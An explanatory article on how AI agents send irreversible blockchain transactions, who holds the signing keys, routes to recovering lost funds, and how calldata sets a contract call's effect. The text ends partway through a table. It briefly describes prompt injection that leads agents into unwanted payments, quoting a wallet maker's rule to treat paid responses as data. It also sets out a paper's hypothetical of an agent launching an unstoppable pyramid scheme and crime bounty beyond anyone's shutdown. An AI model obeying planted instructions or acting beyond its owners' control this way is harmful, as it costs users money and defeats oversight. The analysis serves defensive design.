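# Irreversible blockchain transactions by AI agents, and how to rank tool actions by severity

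## How an AI agent sends a blockchain transaction

A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what. Many computers keep identical copies of it and update them by common rules, with no bank or company in charge. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain that can also run programs. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. In 2026, several large companies began offering wallets for these agents. An agent can now pay for a service, trade, or lend money on a blockchain, and some products let it do so without a person checking each payment.

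Blockchain transactions cannot be undone. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, points out that a mistake with an ordinary web service such as a weather feed yields wrong information, while a mistaken transaction can cause a permanent financial loss. Developers therefore try to rank an agent's possible actions by severity, meaning how much harm an action could do and how much of that harm would be permanent, and to attach spending limits and human approvals to the higher ranks. How well this works depends on what the agent sends to the chain. The request "send 100 USDC to Alice" illustrates most of the details.

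### Accounts, keys and tokens

Each account on Ethereum's ledger has an address, a string of 42 characters that starts with 0x and that the owner can give to anyone. An account controlled by a person or a program also has a private key, a secret number from which software derives the address. Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* likens the private key to a password and the address to an account number. Unlike a bank password, however, a private key cannot be reset.

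To spend from an account, software signs the exact instruction with the account's private key. Anyone can check that the signature matches the sender's address, and only the key can produce a matching one, so whoever controls the key controls the money. The ethereum.org guide *Ethereum accounts* points out that people hold keys rather than the cryptocurrency itself, which stays on the ledger. A wallet is just an application for using an account.

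The other kind of account belongs to a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold and move assets. It has no private key. Its code controls its assets and can make changes only when a transaction triggers it, directly or through another contract. USDC, for example, is a token, which means that a smart contract keeps track of its balances. The company Circle issues it to be worth one US dollar. Alice's USDC balance is a number stored next to her address in the contract, and sending her 100 USDC means having the contract lower the sender's number by 100 and raise hers by the same amount. Ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency, needs no contract because the network tracks ether balances itself.

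### From a sentence to a tool call

A language model produces text, so other software has to turn the text into an action. The usual device is the tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. For the payment to Alice the model might write:

```
{
  "tool": "transfer_token",
  "arguments": {
    "token": "USDC",
    "to": "0xA11CE...",
    "amount": "100"
  }
}
```

"USDC" still has to be converted into the address of a particular contract. Coinbase's *Wallet MCP*, a set of wallet tools for assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, recognises common tokens by their symbols. For other tokens, its search_tokens tool looks up the contract address and the number of decimal places. "Alice" is harder to convert because the ledger doesn't record which address belongs to the Alice the user meant. The agent has to get the address from a contact list, an earlier message or the user,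 and the network treats a wrong address as just as valid as the right one.

The software that receives the call is often an MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that the AI company Anthropic first formalized, according to The Block's *Coinbase-incubated Base blockchain rolls out MCP gateway to AI interfaces*. An MCP server publishes a list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters. The agent's software shows that list to the model, and when the model writes a call, the server runs the tool and returns the result.

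*Model Context Contracts* (Bandara, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this whole route. In its worked example, a smart contract has two operations, one to read a balance and one to transfer funds, and the MCP server offers one tool for each. The researchers trained a Llama-4 model on sentences paired with matching calls. One example pairs "Please send 100 tokens to Alice" with a call to transfer_funds, with Alice as the recipient and 100 as the amount. The call also has fields for the sender's account, a transaction identifier and a digital signature, none of which appear in the sentence.

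### Reading the chain and changing it

Before sending anything, a careful agent checks that the account holds 100 USDC. It does this with a read call (eth_call on Ethereum), which looks up the balance in the copy of the ledger held by a node, one of the computers in the network. The call needs no signature, incurs no network fee and doesn't change the chain.

The payment itself requires a transaction, a signed instruction that changes the state of the chain once a block includes it. *Transactions*, on ethereum.org, lists its fields, which include the sender, the recipient, an amount of ether, the fees offered, a data field and a nonce, a counter that prevents anyone from replaying an old transaction. For a USDC payment to Alice, the recipient field holds the address of the USDC contract, and the amount of ether is zero. Alice's address and the sum are in the data field, or calldata, encoded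 as bytes that also specify which of the contract's functions to run. Someone who reads only the recipient and amount fields therefore can't tell who is being paid or how much.

A wallet can also sign messages that are not themselves transactions, and some of these authorise payments. In x402, a protocol that programs use to pay for web requests, the server answers a request with the status code 402, "Payment Required". The wallet signs an authorisation for the sum, and the agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached. The seller's side can then collect the money on the chain. An agent can therefore spend money without ever sending a transaction, and a safety rule that checks only transactions would miss the payment.

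### From signature to confirmed block

The signed transaction goes out to the network and joins a pool of pending transactions, where others can see it. A validator then includes it in a block, a batch of transactions that extends the ledger. Validators are computers whose owners have put up a deposit to take part in producing blocks. Once the transaction is in a block, it has its first confirmation. As more blocks follow, the network becomes less likely to discard this one, until the block counts as final. After that, according to *Transactions*, only an attack costing many billions of dollars could change the transaction.

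The sender pays a fee for the computation, which is measured in units of gas. A plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 units. In the example in *Transactions*, Bob sends Alice 1 ETH at a price of 200 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit. The fee is 21,000 × 200 = 4,200,000 gwei, or 0.0042 ETH, of which the network destroys 0.00399 ETH and the validator keeps 0.00021 ETH. A transfer of USDC uses more gas because it runs the contract's code. The sender sets a gas limit and gets unused gas back. If the code hits that limit, or the contract rejects the payment because the balance is too small, the network discards every change the transaction made, but the sender still pays for the computation done.

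Agents used to need ether to pay transaction fees, so an account with 100 USDC and no ether could not send the USDC. Wallet companies have largely removed this problem. *Architecture*, by the crypto wallet maker MetaMask, describes an agent wallet in which a relay can submit a token transfer and take its fee out of the token. This is convenient, but it removes an accidental safeguard, because an agent with no ether can still send tokens this way.

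### Narrow and generic tools

The transfer_token tool above is a narrow tool. The agent can still fill in the wrong address or the entire balance, so it is hardly harmless, but whoever set it up knows in advance that the result will be a token transfer. A generic tool takes the address of any contract, the name of any function and whatever arguments that function needs. The same payment then looks like this:

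```
{
  "tool": "call_contract",
  "arguments": {
    "address": "0xA0b8...eB48",
    "function": "transfer(address,uint256)",
    "args": ["0xA11CE...", "100000000"]
  }
}
```

The amount has six more zeros because the USDC contract counts in millionths of a token. With the narrow tool, ordinary software could do that conversion, but here the model may have to do it correctly itself. With a different address, function and arguments, the same tool can read a balance, give a stranger permission to take tokens later or transfer ownership of a contract.

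Coinbase's Wallet MCP offers both kinds of tool. In it, get_portfolio only reads, send and swap are narrow, and send_calls submits a batch of raw contract calls. Coinbase says send_calls is for lending and other financial protocols, multi-step operations and minting NFTs (one-of-a-kind tokens), which go beyond a simple send or swap. Bandara and colleagues' design, with one tool per contract function, suits a contract with two functions. But anyone can deploy a new contract on Ethereum, so a list of narrow tools could never cover them all. With a generic tool, support for another protocol can require only a text file, which Coinbase calls a plugin. The file contains instructions for the model on where to fetch prepared calls and how to pass them to send_calls, and the server needs no change.

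The other advantage of send_calls is that it can batch steps. A deposit with the lending service Moonwell can require a token approval, which lets the service's contract collect the tokens, before the deposit itself. If the agent sends both steps through send_calls, the user approves the batch once, and either both steps succeed or neither does.

Because the tools are so flexible, the model often forwards calldata that it did not write. In many of Coinbase's plugins, the protocol's own server supplies it. Coinbase also ships written guidance with the tools because, without it, models might use write tools without warning the user, skip the approval step or invent parameters. MetaMask's agent wallet also combines plain sends and swaps with raw transactions, and it adds a command that decodes unfamiliar calldata before anyone signs it.

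### Who holds the key

Any tool, narrow or generic, needs authorisation to move money out of an account, so much depends on where the private key is stored and what triggers its use.

The simplest arrangement puts the key in the agent's process. The agent can then do anything the account's owner could do, without anyone else's approval, and so can anyone who breaks into the process. MetaMask's product offers a less exposed version, in which users can use their own seed phrase (the list of words from which a wallet derives its keys) and, according to MetaMask, keep the keys on their own machine. Transactions in this mode are still simulated, but MetaMask applies its trading modes, which define how spending policies work, only to wallets whose keys it keeps on a server.

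A separate signing service can hold the key instead of the agent. It usually keeps the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine should not be able to read. MetaMask's *Design server wallets* describes an architecture in which the agent has a credential that authenticates its requests, and the TEE has the key that controls the funds. The agent can obtain any signature that the service's policy allows on its own. It cannot leak the key because it never has it, but a thief who steals the credential can request the same signatures. Some services also split the key into shares so that, for example, two of three parties must take part in every signature. Algithami notes that one of those parties can be the user's phone or an independent policy checker, either of which can refuse to sign.

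The rules can also be enforced on the chain. A smart-contract wallet is an account whose code controls which requests it accepts. Under ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard for such wallets, the agent signs a request with a session key, which is a key with limited permissions that the wallet's code accepts. A service called a bundler packs the request into an ordinary transaction. A shared contract called EntryPoint then runs the wallet's validation code and makes the requested call only if the check passes. The agent can act alone within the limits the code sets for that key, such as a maximum of 100 USDC a day in swaps on one exchange.

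That limit holds even when an attacker controls the agent, which Algithami considers a much stronger guarantee than trust in the agent's behaviour. But a rule that lists the permitted contracts and not the permitted functions also allows functions that its writer never considered. A newer Ethereum feature, EIP-7702, lets an ordinary account borrow a contract's code. *Ethereum accounts* explains that the account can change or clear its link to the contract with a new authorisation, so rules enforced through that code restrain an agent only if someone else holds the account's original key.

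Finally, a human can sign each transaction, so the agent can only read and propose on its own. In Coinbase's Wallet MCP, a call to send returns a link. The user opens it and reviews the payment in the wallet, and the agent checks back until the user has decided. The MCP server never has access to the private key, according to the launch announcement quoted by The Block.

Algithami similarly sorts existing systems into five patterns by how much authority the agent has. In the first, agents only read data. In the second, they prepare a transaction and simulate it on a copy of the chain, but a person signs it. In the third, delegated execution, agents act under session keys or similar limited grants. In the fourth, autonomous signing, agents get signatures without a person in the loop. In the fifth, several agents share the decision, with some proposing, some checking and one executing. The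 survey presents these patterns in order of rising authority and risk, which seems inconsistent with its argument that a quorum of agents is less dangerous than a single autonomous signer. The order is based on a judgement about designs, not a count of losses.

Products on the market in late 2026 cover most of this range, and the large providers have put much of their effort into the signing service. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) announced Coinbase's version in February, which caps spending per session and per transaction instead of requiring a person to approve each payment. Coinbase also sells a wallet in which a person approves every write. The agentic wallet works on Base (a blockchain that Coinbase incubated), Polygon and Solana, according to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*.

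MetaMask followed in June, according to The Block's *MetaMask debuts Agent Wallet giving AI bots self-custody access to Ethereum* (2026). With its server wallet, a person has to approve a transaction only when the policy requires it or a threat scan flags it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, instead connects agents to other companies' wallets, either Coinbase's or those of Stripe's Privy. The service has been open to all customers since August 18, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). The developer sets a spending limit for the session and the agent then pays on its own, according to AWS's preview announcement, *Agents that transact* (2026). For a payment from a Privy wallet, the service checks the limit, retrieves the signing key and signs, according to Privy's *AgentCore Payments*.

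Coinbase and MetaMask both describe their agent wallets as "self-custody", even when the key is stored on a server. The term doesn't specify what an agent can use the key to sign.

A valid signature also does not prove that the user wanted the payment. An attacker can cause an unwanted payment through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or a token's description. This works because the model receives the user's request and the planted text in the same stream of words and cannot reliably tell them apart. Coinbase warns about this in its instructions for x402 payments, saying that an agent should treat a paid service's response as outside data and should not obey any text in it that asks for a signature, a transfer of funds or a secret.

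## What can and cannot be undone after confirmation

If an agent pays 100 USDC to the wrong address, the sender may still be able to stop the transaction while it is pending. Once it is final, recovery depends on other people, such as the recipient, the company that issues the token, the administrators of a contract or, very rarely, the people who run the network.

### Before a block includes the transaction

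Cancelling is free until the wallet signs, because the request has not reached the network. After that the transaction is pending, and the sender can still try to replace it. MetaMask's *How to speed up or cancel a pending transaction* describes signing a second transaction with the same nonce (the counter that prevents replays) and a higher fee. The network accepts only one transaction for each nonce, so if a validator picks up the replacement first, the original can never go through. The replacement can simply send 0 ETH from the account to itself.

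To replace a pending transaction, MetaMask recommends raising the priority fee, which encourages validators to include the transaction sooner, by at least 10% and the maximum fee by at least 30%. If the original offered a priority fee of 30 gwei, the replacement should offer 33 to 35. A sender with several pending transactions has to start with the oldest, because the network processes them in nonce order.

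Cancellation is possible only before the first confirmation, and it works best on transactions that are stuck because their fee is too low. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if an agent pays the going rate, its owner may have only seconds to notice a mistake and replace the transaction by offering a higher fee.

### During execution

A transaction included in a block can still fail, which cancels its changes but not its fee. Developers call this a revert, and they can write conditions into a contract that trigger one (Alchemy, *What does it mean to revert transactions?*). *EIP-3978* (Bukov and Melnik, 2021) proposes refunding the part of the fee that pays for cancelled changes, but it has stalled.

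Reverts protect a sender who can state a condition in advance. In Alchemy's example, a trader made a swap on Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. The contract reverted the swap because the trader would have received less than the required minimum. The price had probably moved between signing and inclusion in a block. The trader lost the fee but kept the tokens. A payment to the wrong Alice breaks no such condition, so the USDC contract carries it out.

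A revert can also affect only part of a transaction. When one contract calls another, the first can catch the second's failure and continue. The transaction then succeeds even though one of its steps had no effect, and an agent that checks only the overall status would miss the failure.

### Between the first confirmation and finality

A confirmed block can still drop out of the chain in a reorganisation, or reorg. If a block arrives late, or two blocks compete for the same place, the network may settle on a version of recent history that omits one of them. Ben Edgington, who coordinates the Ethereum Foundation's work on faster finality, explains that the displaced transactions usually return to the pending pool and enter a later block. An accidental reorg is therefore unlikely to undo a sender's mistake, though in principle the sender could replace the payment while it waits. Reorgs are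 more dangerous for recipients, because a very powerful attacker could use a deliberate one to spend the same money twice.

Finality removes this danger. Ethereum's validators vote in rounds of 32 slots, each 12 seconds long, and a block becomes final after two rounds in which validators with at least two-thirds of the stake (the ether they have deposited) agree on it. Two rounds take 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds. A transaction also waits an average of half a round before its first full round begins, so finality takes 960 seconds, or 16 minutes, on average.

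Edgington sets out two guarantees. If attackers have less than a third of the stake, the network can never finalise two conflicting histories. If they have more and manage to do it, they lose at least a third of all staked ether, which came to almost 13 million ETH when Edgington was writing.

Many services don't wait the full 16 minutes. A newer confirmation rule can show within about 13 seconds that a reorg will not remove a block, but only if the network is running smoothly and no attacker is too powerful. Circle's service for moving USDC between chains offers a standard transfer that waits for finality and a fast one that waits for two blocks, or about 20 seconds. Circle charges a fee for the fast version and limits the total amount in transit, because it could lose money in a reorg.

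Ethereum's researchers want to cut the time to finality to about ten seconds. *All You Need to Know About One-Round Finality* describes one possible step. More than 95% of validators normally vote in each round, so the network could often finalise a block after a single round if it accepted a slightly lower tolerance for attackers. Edgington expects the first major change in 2027 at the earliest. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, mainly changes how validators build and process blocks. In late November it still had no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

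Solana, another large blockchain, is already far faster. On October 21 it replaced its voting system and cut finality from 12.8 seconds to about 150 milliseconds, according to figures from the engineering firm Anza in The Block's *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026). If validators with at least 80% of the stake approve a block in the first round, it should be final after about 100 milliseconds. If validators with 60 to 80% approve it, a slower path takes about 150 milliseconds. Crypto Valley Journal's *Solana Alpenglow upgrade to cut finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026) reports that Solana treats the 150 milliseconds as an expectation, not a constant. Nobody can react in that time, so on Solana any human check on an agent has to come before the signature.

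### Help from the recipient or the token issuer

The simplest way to recover a final payment is for the recipient to send it back. This sometimes happens even after a theft. In August 2021 a hacker took about $610 million in tokens from Poly Network, a service that moves assets between blockchains, and returned nearly all of it over the following weeks. Poly Network had publicly appealed to the hacker and offered a reward of $500,000. But the sender has to reach the recipient, who may prefer to keep the money. An address may also belong to nobody, or to a contract with no function for paying tokens out, in which case nobody can return the payment.

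The company that issues a token may be able to help if the recipient won't. Marino and Juels (2026) mention in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that the issuers of USDC and USDT can freeze funds selectively. The token's contract keeps a list of blocked addresses and blocks transfers from them. During the Poly Network theft, Tether, which issues USDT, froze about $33 million of it before the hacker could move it.

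A freeze stops the money from moving but doesn't return it. Tether's contract also lets the company destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the rightful owner, which comes close to a refund. Both steps are at the company's discretion, and issuers mostly use their powers in response to crime and legal orders, so someone whose agent sent 100 USDC to a mistyped address can't count on them. Issuers can freeze only their own tokens. If a thief swaps USDC for ether, Circle can't freeze the ether, and no other company can either, because ether has no issuer.

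### Help from a contract's administrators

Many contracts have administrators whose keys let them pause the contract or replace its code. Both powers were used in response to a theft in April 2026, when an attacker took about $292 million of rsETH, a token from the Kelp DAO project, by exploiting a bridge, a service that moves tokens between chains. Kelp paused its contracts, and the analytics company Chainalysis credited the pause with helping to prevent a possible second theft of $95 million, according to Value The Markets' *KelpDAO and LayerZero Dispute Over $292 Million Exploit*.

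The pause did not recover the tokens already taken, which the attacker used as collateral to borrow about $236 million in ether-based tokens from lending services. Some of the proceeds, 30,766 ETH worth about $71 million, went to an address on Arbitrum One, a chain that relies on Ethereum for its security. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported that Arbitrum's Security Council had moved this ether to a frozen wallet.

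Arbitrum's Security Council moved the ether without the attacker's key. The council can change Arbitrum's core contracts in an emergency if nine of its 12 members sign. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council upgraded a contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, adding a function that could impersonate the sender of a transaction. It used this function to impersonate the attacker and send the ether to a holding address, then restored the contract's old code, all in a single step.

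The council had saved about a quarter of the stolen sum, but a legal claim complicated its return to the victims. On May 1, lawyers for people with unpaid US court judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice, claiming the ether on the theory that North Korean hackers had stolen it. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* reported that Arbitrum's community voted to release the money for the victims anyway, though the court order was likely to block the transfer. According to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote*, the court later allowed a vote on moving the ether to the lending service Aave while the legal proceedings continued.

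Most commenters on the council's announcement approved of the rescue, but several worried about the precedent. The council had shown that it could move anyone's ether on Arbitrum, and it had published no rules for when it would do so. An administrator who can undo a mistake can also take money from people who have done nothing wrong, and so can anyone who steals enough of the administrators' keys.

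### Changing the ledger by agreement

Ether on Ethereum itself has no issuer and no Security Council. If the recipient refuses to return it, the transfer can be reversed on the chain only if the people who run the network change the ledger. The software will not replace a final block in normal operation, but people can agree to run different software. Decentralized Thoughts' *Finality Is in the Eye of the Behodler* (2025) therefore argues that finality is always conditional on beliefs about the future.

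They did this in 2016 to recover money from The DAO, an investment fund in the form of a smart contract. An attacker had exploited a bug to drain ether from it. Wilcke (2016) set out the plan in *To fork or not to fork*. At block 1,920,000, the network's software would move all the ether in a list of accounts connected with the fund to a recovery contract. Investors could then withdraw 1 ETH for every 100 DAO tokens. Wilcke wrote that no single body, including the Ethereum Foundation, could make this decision. An online vote by holders of ether determined the default setting in Geth, one of the main programs for running an Ethereum node. Anyone who disagreed could choose the other setting.

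The change took effect on July 20, 2016. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that it had moved about 12 million ETH and that roughly 85% of miners (who produced the blocks at the time) had adopted it. The recovery contract had already paid out about 4.5 million ETH. Some people kept running the old version, in which the attacker kept the gains, and that version still exists as a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

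*EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) describes this as an "irregular state change", meaning that the software altered certain balances at a chosen block and left the earlier record alone. Although people often call it a rollback, it erased no blocks, so Edgington can say that Ethereum has never rewritten its history.

The rescue was possible because the DAO's own rules locked withdrawn funds for 30 days, which gave the community time to act. There was no such lock when hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Some people called for another intervention. According to CoinGape's *Ethereum Developer Reveals Why A Chain Rollback Isn’t Feasible*, Ethereum developer Tim Beiko replied that the thieves had already moved the money and that too much real economic activity now depended on the chain.

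An agent's owner has even less chance of recovering lost money this way. A draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal would have created a standard procedure for it, but Ethereum never adopted it. The draft's example is a crowdsale that publishes the wrong address, to which 328 people send a total of 501 ETH.

### Delays and reversible tokens

The 30-day lock in The DAO suggests that building a delay into the payment is more practical. A contract can hold the money for a set time, during which the sender, or someone both sides trust, can cancel the payment.

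In 2022 Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford proposed a version of this for tokens in general and built a prototype. They called it ERC-20R, after ERC-20, the standard that most Ethereum tokens follow. For a short period after a transfer, the sender can ask a group of judges to freeze the disputed tokens. The judges then hear the case and either return the tokens or release them. If the recipient has already passed the tokens on, the system traces them to later accounts and freezes them there. Marino and Juels list reversible transactions among the safeguards for AI agents that deserve more research.

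In April 2025 Circle published Refund Protocol, a contract that holds a stablecoin payment until an agreed time. An arbiter can settle a dispute by refunding the buyer or paying the seller, but can't send the money anywhere else. That September, Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, told the *Financial Times* that the company was looking at ways to reverse payments in cases of fraud while keeping settlement final.

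All these designs have the same drawback. Until the dispute period ends, a seller can't be sure of keeping the money, so they may want to hold back the goods or charge more. Other contracts are also designed to use a token as soon as they receive it. An agent that sends ordinary USDC can't add a dispute period afterwards.

### What "irreversible" means in practice

In each of these cases, someone other than the sender had to agree to help. A blockchain transaction is therefore irreversible in the sense that the sender can't undo it alone, but the money can sometimes be recovered. The chances depend a good deal on the asset and the chain. A large theft of USDT may lead to a freeze, while a small mistaken payment in ether on Ethereum is almost certainly gone unless the recipient chooses to return it.

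Card payments give the payer much more recourse. A cardholder who disputes a payment can ask their bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant's bank if the card network's rules allow it. The merchant can contest this by a deadline. If the merchant has spent the money or gone out of business, the merchant's bank usually has to cover it. A blockchain has no equivalent of the merchant's bank, so the routes above can recover money only from wherever it has ended up.

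Bank transfers, like blockchain payments, can be hard to reverse. The sender's bank can ask for a mistaken transfer back, but the receiving bank often needs its customer's consent to return it. If the request is refused, the sender may have to sue. The main advantage over a blockchain is that the receiving bank knows who its customer is.

### Contracts that nobody can switch off

Marino and Juels think that AI agents make these problems considerably worse. Their argument starts from four properties of blockchains. The first is sovereignty, meaning no intermediary such as a bank or government can stop a payment. The second is immutability, meaning nobody can edit the record. The third is pseudonymity, meaning accounts have addresses instead of names. The fourth is trustless exchange, in which a contract pays automatically when someone meets its conditions, so strangers can do business without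 trusting each other.

They illustrate the dangers with an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can remove the contract, and it may be very hard to work out which agent created it. The agent could spend the proceeds on a second contract that pays a bounty to whoever commits a particular crime. Some developers already run agents on decentralised networks of TEEs, the sealed processor areas that also protect wallet keys. If this agent ran on such a network, there might be no way to shut it down either. Even if it stopped, the pyramid scheme could keep attracting victims for years.

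Scams of this kind already exist without AI. Forsage, which Marino and Juels cite, was a set of smart contracts that began operating in 2020. US regulators sued its founders and promoters in 2022. They alleged that Forsage was a pyramid scheme that had raised more than $300 million, and that its promotion continued after authorities in the Philippines and Montana ordered it to stop.

Still, Marino and Juels overstate the first two properties. They write that nobody can ever freeze a blockchain account or reverse a transaction, but Tether and the Arbitrum council have both frozen funds, and the council moved ether out of an address without the owner's consent. Elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge issuer freezes, and in a section on opposing views they mention possible rollbacks and contracts with "escape hatches". Contracts are not always permanent either. In a single operation, Arbitrum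 replaced the code behind one of its contracts and then restored the old code.

The argument does hold for a contract whose creator gave nobody the power to pause or change it. A scammer has good reason to create such a contract, and an agent that wants to keep its scheme going might too. Other people could still make the contract less profitable. Circle could freeze any USDC it held, wallets could warn their users, and exchanges could refuse money that came from it. But these measures would have little effect if the contract dealt only in ether and its users avoided the big exchanges.

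Many of the harms in the paper are also possible with ordinary money. People have long run pyramid schemes through bank accounts, and paid bribes and hired killers in cash, which is anonymous and hard to recover. Marino and Juels compare cryptocurrency with money in banks, which must identify customers and can block payments. The comparison makes more sense for software than for people, because software can't carry cash. It also can't open a bank account without a person's or company's identity, but it needs only a pair of keys to hold ether. An agent that was no longer under anyone's control could therefore own money, receive more and pay people. This seems to me the most important new risk in the paper, and freezing stablecoins would only partly reduce it.

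The automatic bounty is less convincing. A contract can pay out only if it can verify that someone has done the work. That is easy for events on the blockchain, but for a crime in the physical world the contract needs an outside data source that people would have to trust. The paper also relies on scenarios and gives no figures for how often agents cause harm of this kind.

Its recommendations don't depend on the more extreme scenarios. Marino and Juels want developers to test agents before giving them access to cryptocurrency, cap the agents' spending, and require extra signatures or human approval for unusual payments. They also suggest kill switches for contracts that agents create. A kill switch has to be in the contract's code before the agent deploys it, so this would work only if developers control which contracts their agents can deploy.

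### Legal claims and platform terms

A court can order someone to repay money even when nobody can reverse the transaction on the blockchain. In the United States, the most relevant law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 states have adopted. Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that section 10 of the act lets a customer legally reverse a transaction made through an automated agent if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error. A company can't take this right away with a disclaimer. Another provision may allow a reversal if the two sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the mistake, but one of them didn't follow it.

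Stern and Greenwood advise companies to let customers review each purchase before it goes through. Doing so satisfies the act, and a customer who could have corrected an error but didn't has arguably accepted the purchase.

The act less clearly helps someone whose own agent makes the mistake. Section 10 covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 1 into a store's ordering bot. It fits much less well when the shopper's own agent misreads a request and pays a stranger. Stern and Greenwood read the rule more broadly but describe the implications as largely untested. They ask, for example, whether any purchase by an agent could count as final before the user has had time to check it.

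General contract law also sometimes lets a person out of a contract because of a mistake about one of its basic assumptions, if the mistake matters enough and the person did not bear the risk of it. Either the other side must also have had reason to know about the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be grossly unfair. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. If the agent had mentioned the Texas conference in its note to the French hotel, the hotel might have had reason to know. A plain token transfer seldom includes such a clue.

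The owner could also sue the company that provided the agent. Klungness and Rosenthal, in *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto*, expect claims for negligence, faulty design and inadequate warnings. They advise companies to protect themselves with disclaimers and liability limits in their terms of service.

Finder, a personal finance site, reviewed the 2026 disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, which all let retail customers trade through AI agents, and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood does not supervise or audit its customers' agents, and customers assume all the risk of the agents' trades. Its support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, which might help establish what went wrong. Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions. Coinbase also sells a separate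 product, Coinbase Advisor, as a registered fiduciary, which means it has a legal duty to act in the client's interest. The customer still has to approve every action and takes full responsibility for the trading.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects brokerage accounts, covers up to $500,000 per customer if a broker fails and assets go missing, but it does not cover a trade the customer never intended. The owner of an independent bot has no platform to complain to. One such bot, Lobstar Wilde, sent its entire holdings to a stranger by mistake in February.

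US regulators have not settled who should bear these losses. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, expects firms to supervise the AI tools they use, but it wrote its rules before customers began connecting agents from other companies. In June the House Financial Services Committee asked the Securities and Exchange Commission who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, and Finder found no public reply. For now, customers who sign up for MetaMask's Transaction Shield service can get up to $10,000 in transaction protection.

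## How the arguments of a contract call determine its effect

Few mistakes can be reversed after confirmation, so to stop a harmful transaction, an owner has to recognise it before the wallet signs. The owner can't tell much from the name of a generic tool such as call_contract, because the effect depends on the calldata, the receiving contract and the state of the chain when the call executes.

### Reading calldata by hand

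Here is the 68-byte calldata for paying 100 USDC to Alice, using an invented address for her. Each pair of characters stands for one byte, and the line breaks are only for legibility.

```
a9059cbb
000000000000000000000000a11ce5b7d20c94e86f13a7052bd9f4c8e1760a3d
0000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000005f5e100
```

The *Contract ABI Specification* for Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts, sets out the format. The first four bytes, a9059cbb, are the function selector. Software computes it from the function's name and argument types, written here as transfer(address,uint256). Programmers call this text the function's signature, but it is unrelated to the signature that authorises a transaction. The software hashes the text with Keccak-256, which turns any input into 32 random-looking bytes, and keeps the first four. The contract compares the selector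 with those of its own functions and runs the one that matches.

The arguments follow, each in a block of 32 bytes. An address has only 20 bytes, so 12 bytes of zeros come before Alice's. The last block is a whole number in base 16, where 5f5e100 means 100,000,000, the number of millionths in 100 USDC. For an argument without a fixed length, such as a list, the block contains the position later in the calldata where the data begins. A list can contain the calldata of other calls.

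The token depends on which contract receives the call, and the payer is the account that makes it. The 68 bytes identify neither. If the agent sent the same bytes to the contract for WBTC, a token that represents bitcoin, Alice would receive one whole WBTC. Hgraph's *ERC-20* lists eight decimals for WBTC, so 100,000,000 units make one token.

Hgraph also lists 095ea7b3 as the selector of approve, the function that grants a token approval. Like transfer, approve takes an address and a number, so replacing the first four bytes of the calldata and keeping the other 64 turns the payment into permission for Alice to take up to 100 USDC whenever she likes.

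Calldata doesn't include function or parameter names, so decoding it requires a description of the contract's functions. Without one, software can look up the selector in a list of known functions, but this is partly guesswork because functions with different names can share a selector, which is four bytes long and has about 4.3 billion possible values. Ethereum's *ERC-1967*, a standard for upgradeable contracts, warns that a developer can use such a clash to hide a backdoor in a contract that seems harmless. Even the correct name doesn't establish what a function does, because anyone can deploy a contract with a function called transfer that does something else.

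The purpose of an ordinary transfer can also be unclear from its arguments. In an example from *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026), a user asks an agent to deposit all their USDC with Hyperliquid, an exchange. The agent transfers 54,331,159 units, or 54.33 USDC, to a bridge contract, and the exchange credits the user's account. Someone who didn't recognise the bridge's address would see only a payment of the user's whole balance to an unfamiliar address.

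### Eight calls through one tool

The calls in the table below all use the same tool, call_contract, and differ only in their inputs. All of them are assumed to succeed, so the agent's wallet is assumed to have administrator rights over the contract in the ownership and upgrade calls.

| Function and arguments | What changes at once | What becomes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| balanceOf(wallet) | Nothing | Nothing |
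| transfer(Alice, 100 USDC) | 100 USDC moves to Alice | Alice can spend the money, but can't take more |
| approve(spender, 100 USDC) | The token contract records an allowance, and no tokens move | The spender can take up to 100 USDC, all at once or in parts |
| approve(spender, 2^256 − 1) | The token contract records the largest possible allowance, and no tokens move | The spender can take all the wallet's USDC, including any that arrives later |
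| setApprovalForAll(operator, true) | The NFT contract records the operator, and no NFTs move | The operator can transfer every NFT the wallet has in that contract |
| transferOwnership(new owner) | The wallet loses its administrator rights to the new owner | The new owner can use every power the contract reserves for its owner, such as withdrawing funds |
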